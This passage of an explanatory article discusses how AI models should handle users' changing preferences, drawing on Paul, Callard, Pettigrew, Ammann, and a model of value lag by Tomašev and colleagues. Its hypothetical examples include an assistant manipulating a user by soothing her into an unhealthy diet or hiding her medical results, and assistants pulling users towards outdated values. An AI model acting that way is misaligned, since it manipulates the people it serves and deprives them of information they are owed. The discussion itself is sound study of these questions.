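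The answer therefore depends on weights that somebody has to choose, and on the assumption that the scores of different selves can be compared on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues add that plans may become inconsistent if Derek resets the weights at every decision. He might give up his job to write, then give up writing, and end up with neither. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that dividing a person into moments ignores the unity of a life, in which the same person makes plans and carries them out.

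In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul doubts that people can assign reliable values to such choices. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people something they couldn't have known beforehand and change what they care about. Derek can't know what a poet's life would be like for him until he lives it, and by then he will judge it differently. On Paul's view, he might instead ask whether he wants to discover what that life is like. If Paul is right, an assistant should be wary of presenting a forecast of Derek's happiness as decisive.

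One reply is that Derek can learn from other poets and weigh the probabilities, as he would with any uncertain choice. The example also assumes that he would hate the life, but a real assistant could only estimate whether he would. Paul's argument matters less for Alice, who has presumably eaten a burger before.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is more hopeful that people can change themselves rationally. People often work towards values they only partly grasp. For example, someone who gets little from classical music might take a course to learn to love it. Alice's first instruction may have been part of an effort to become someone who cares about her health. In that case, a craving for a burger is an expected difficulty, and an assistant that gave in every time would undermine her. Derek might need years of practice before he could appreciate a poet's life, so early unhappiness wouldn't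 prove he had made a mistake.

An aspiration gets part of its justification from values the person doesn't have yet, but a recruit being drawn into a cult could describe that process in the same terms. An assistant would also have to tell whether Alice had slipped or given up her aspiration, since either could lead to the same order.

### Judging how the change came about

Another approach is to ask whether the change was legitimate, instead of choosing between the selves before and after it. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgement. Pettigrew pointed out that a manipulative nudge can pass this test by changing that judgement, and proposed that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. If Alice's assistant soothed her until she was content with an unhealthy diet, it would pass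 the first test but fail Pettigrew's. Unambiguous desirability extends Pettigrew's test to longer series of actions.

But Pettigrew's test would also rule out some changes that people are right to make. Nora Ammann, in her work on legitimate value change, instead treats a change as suspect if the process behind it weakens the person's ability to refuse it or correct its course. An assistant that hid Alice's medical results would fail Ammann's test. If Alice read the results, discussed them with a doctor and relaxed her diet, the change could be legitimate even though her earlier self would have objected.

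Kanwal and Tran's paper on "constructive alignment" proposes that designers govern how preferences develop under an AI system's influence. Changes in a person's values should be coherent, endorsed on reflection, based on good information, protected from manipulation, and empowering when the person is uncertain. The paper also distinguishes layers of preference, from passing wants through practical goals and personal commitments to abstract values. Alice's request for a burger may be a passing want that leaves her commitment to her health intact. If so, her conflicting preferences belong to the same Alice, and the assistant doesn't need to defend an earlier Alice against a later one.

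These criteria can conflict. Someone who leaves a religion may endorse the change on reflection, even though it breaks sharply with their earlier values. Relying on reflection also raises again the question of which self should endorse the change, since the converted Bob would endorse his conversion. As the kidney study showed, reflection and tiredness can lead to the same choices, so an assistant would need evidence about how the change happened.

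Asking what people would want with better information doesn't fully solve the problem either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this works when someone's preferences change because they have learned something. But if a person's values change through drift or deliberate effort, their new preferences may be no better informed than the old ones.

### Norms for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, instead of trying to satisfy anyone's preferences. They argue that existing training already works roughly this way. People who compare chatbot replies for a developer usually judge how helpful or harmless the replies are, which may differ from what they would want for themselves.

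One proposal is to model a general-purpose assistant on a good human assistant. Such an assistant would admit that it might misunderstand what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it would help the person decide without pretending to know the best answer. It would respect the person's values, allow those values to grow, and take other people's interests into account.

Such an assistant might honestly describe poets' lives to Derek, help him try a month of writing, and leave the decision to him. It might remind Alice of her earlier instruction and ask whether she wants to withdraw it. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, which could justify refusing her. Whether the assistant should refuse might depend on its role, since Alice could reasonably expect more resistance from a service she had hired to enforce her diet than from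 a food delivery app.

Somebody still has to choose the standard. People who disagree about whether to serve Alice the burger will probably also disagree about what a good assistant would do, or about which changes are legitimate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this, and want the people affected to negotiate and agree on the standards. This at least makes the choice public, whereas with an objective such as final reward, the choice is hidden in a formula that users never see. Carroll and colleagues are also cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, often in ways that everyone finds acceptable, without a general theory of whose wishes count.

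### Whole societies

Societies change their minds too, and an assistant that holds each user to old preferences could slow the process. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this. Each user has a set of values, and each user's assistant keeps a record of them. Society also has a set of norms, which drift or suddenly jump. Leaving out social influence and random variation, the model works as follows at each step:

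Change in the user's values = α × (record − values) + w × (norms − values)

Change in the record = λ × (values − record)

α is how strongly the assistant pulls users towards its record of them, w is how quickly users adapt to society's norms, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its record. If norms move at a steady speed, the user ends up behind them by:

Lag = (1 / w) × (1 + α / λ)

With the paper's usual settings of w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, the equations give these results for a single user:

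| Assistant's pull, α | Lag behind steadily moving norms | Time to close two-thirds of the gap after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | 22 steps |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 43 steps |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 132 steps |

Updating the record faster helps. With α = 0.5, raising λ to 0.5 cuts the lag from 120 steps to 40.

Users may not notice the problem. In the model, they use an assistant less when its record doesn't fit them, but under steady drift the record stays 1/λ, or 10, steps behind the user, however far both have fallen behind society. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They describe a strongly influenced population as trapped after a large shock, but in the single-user equations, users eventually catch up if the norms stop moving.

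The delay can also spread to society. If institutions follow what people currently value, users who change slowly make the norms change slowly too, which the paper calls double stagnation. If institutions adjust to people as quickly as people adjust to norms, norms move at half their outside rate of change when assistants have no pull, a third when α = 0.1, and a seventh when α = 0.5.

The model uses no data from real users, and its main result follows from the assumption that assistants pull people towards the values they used to hold. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems changed people's views, including one in which short conversations weakened belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. The experiments are good evidence that AI can influence people, but those systems were arguing for something new. An assistant that reflects users' old opinions back at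 them might have a weaker or different effect.

The paper's proposed remedy is adaptive alignment, in which the assistant reduces its pull and updates its record faster when a user falls behind society's norms. Reducing the pull alone was not enough in the simulations, because the outdated record drew users back once the pull returned.

This remedy would require designers to measure how far a user's values are from society's norms, and to assume that the norms are right. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats every change in norms as an improvement, and that keeping older values might protect people if a society began to abandon human rights. In such a society, the adaptive assistant would weaken its influence on the users who still believed in human rights.
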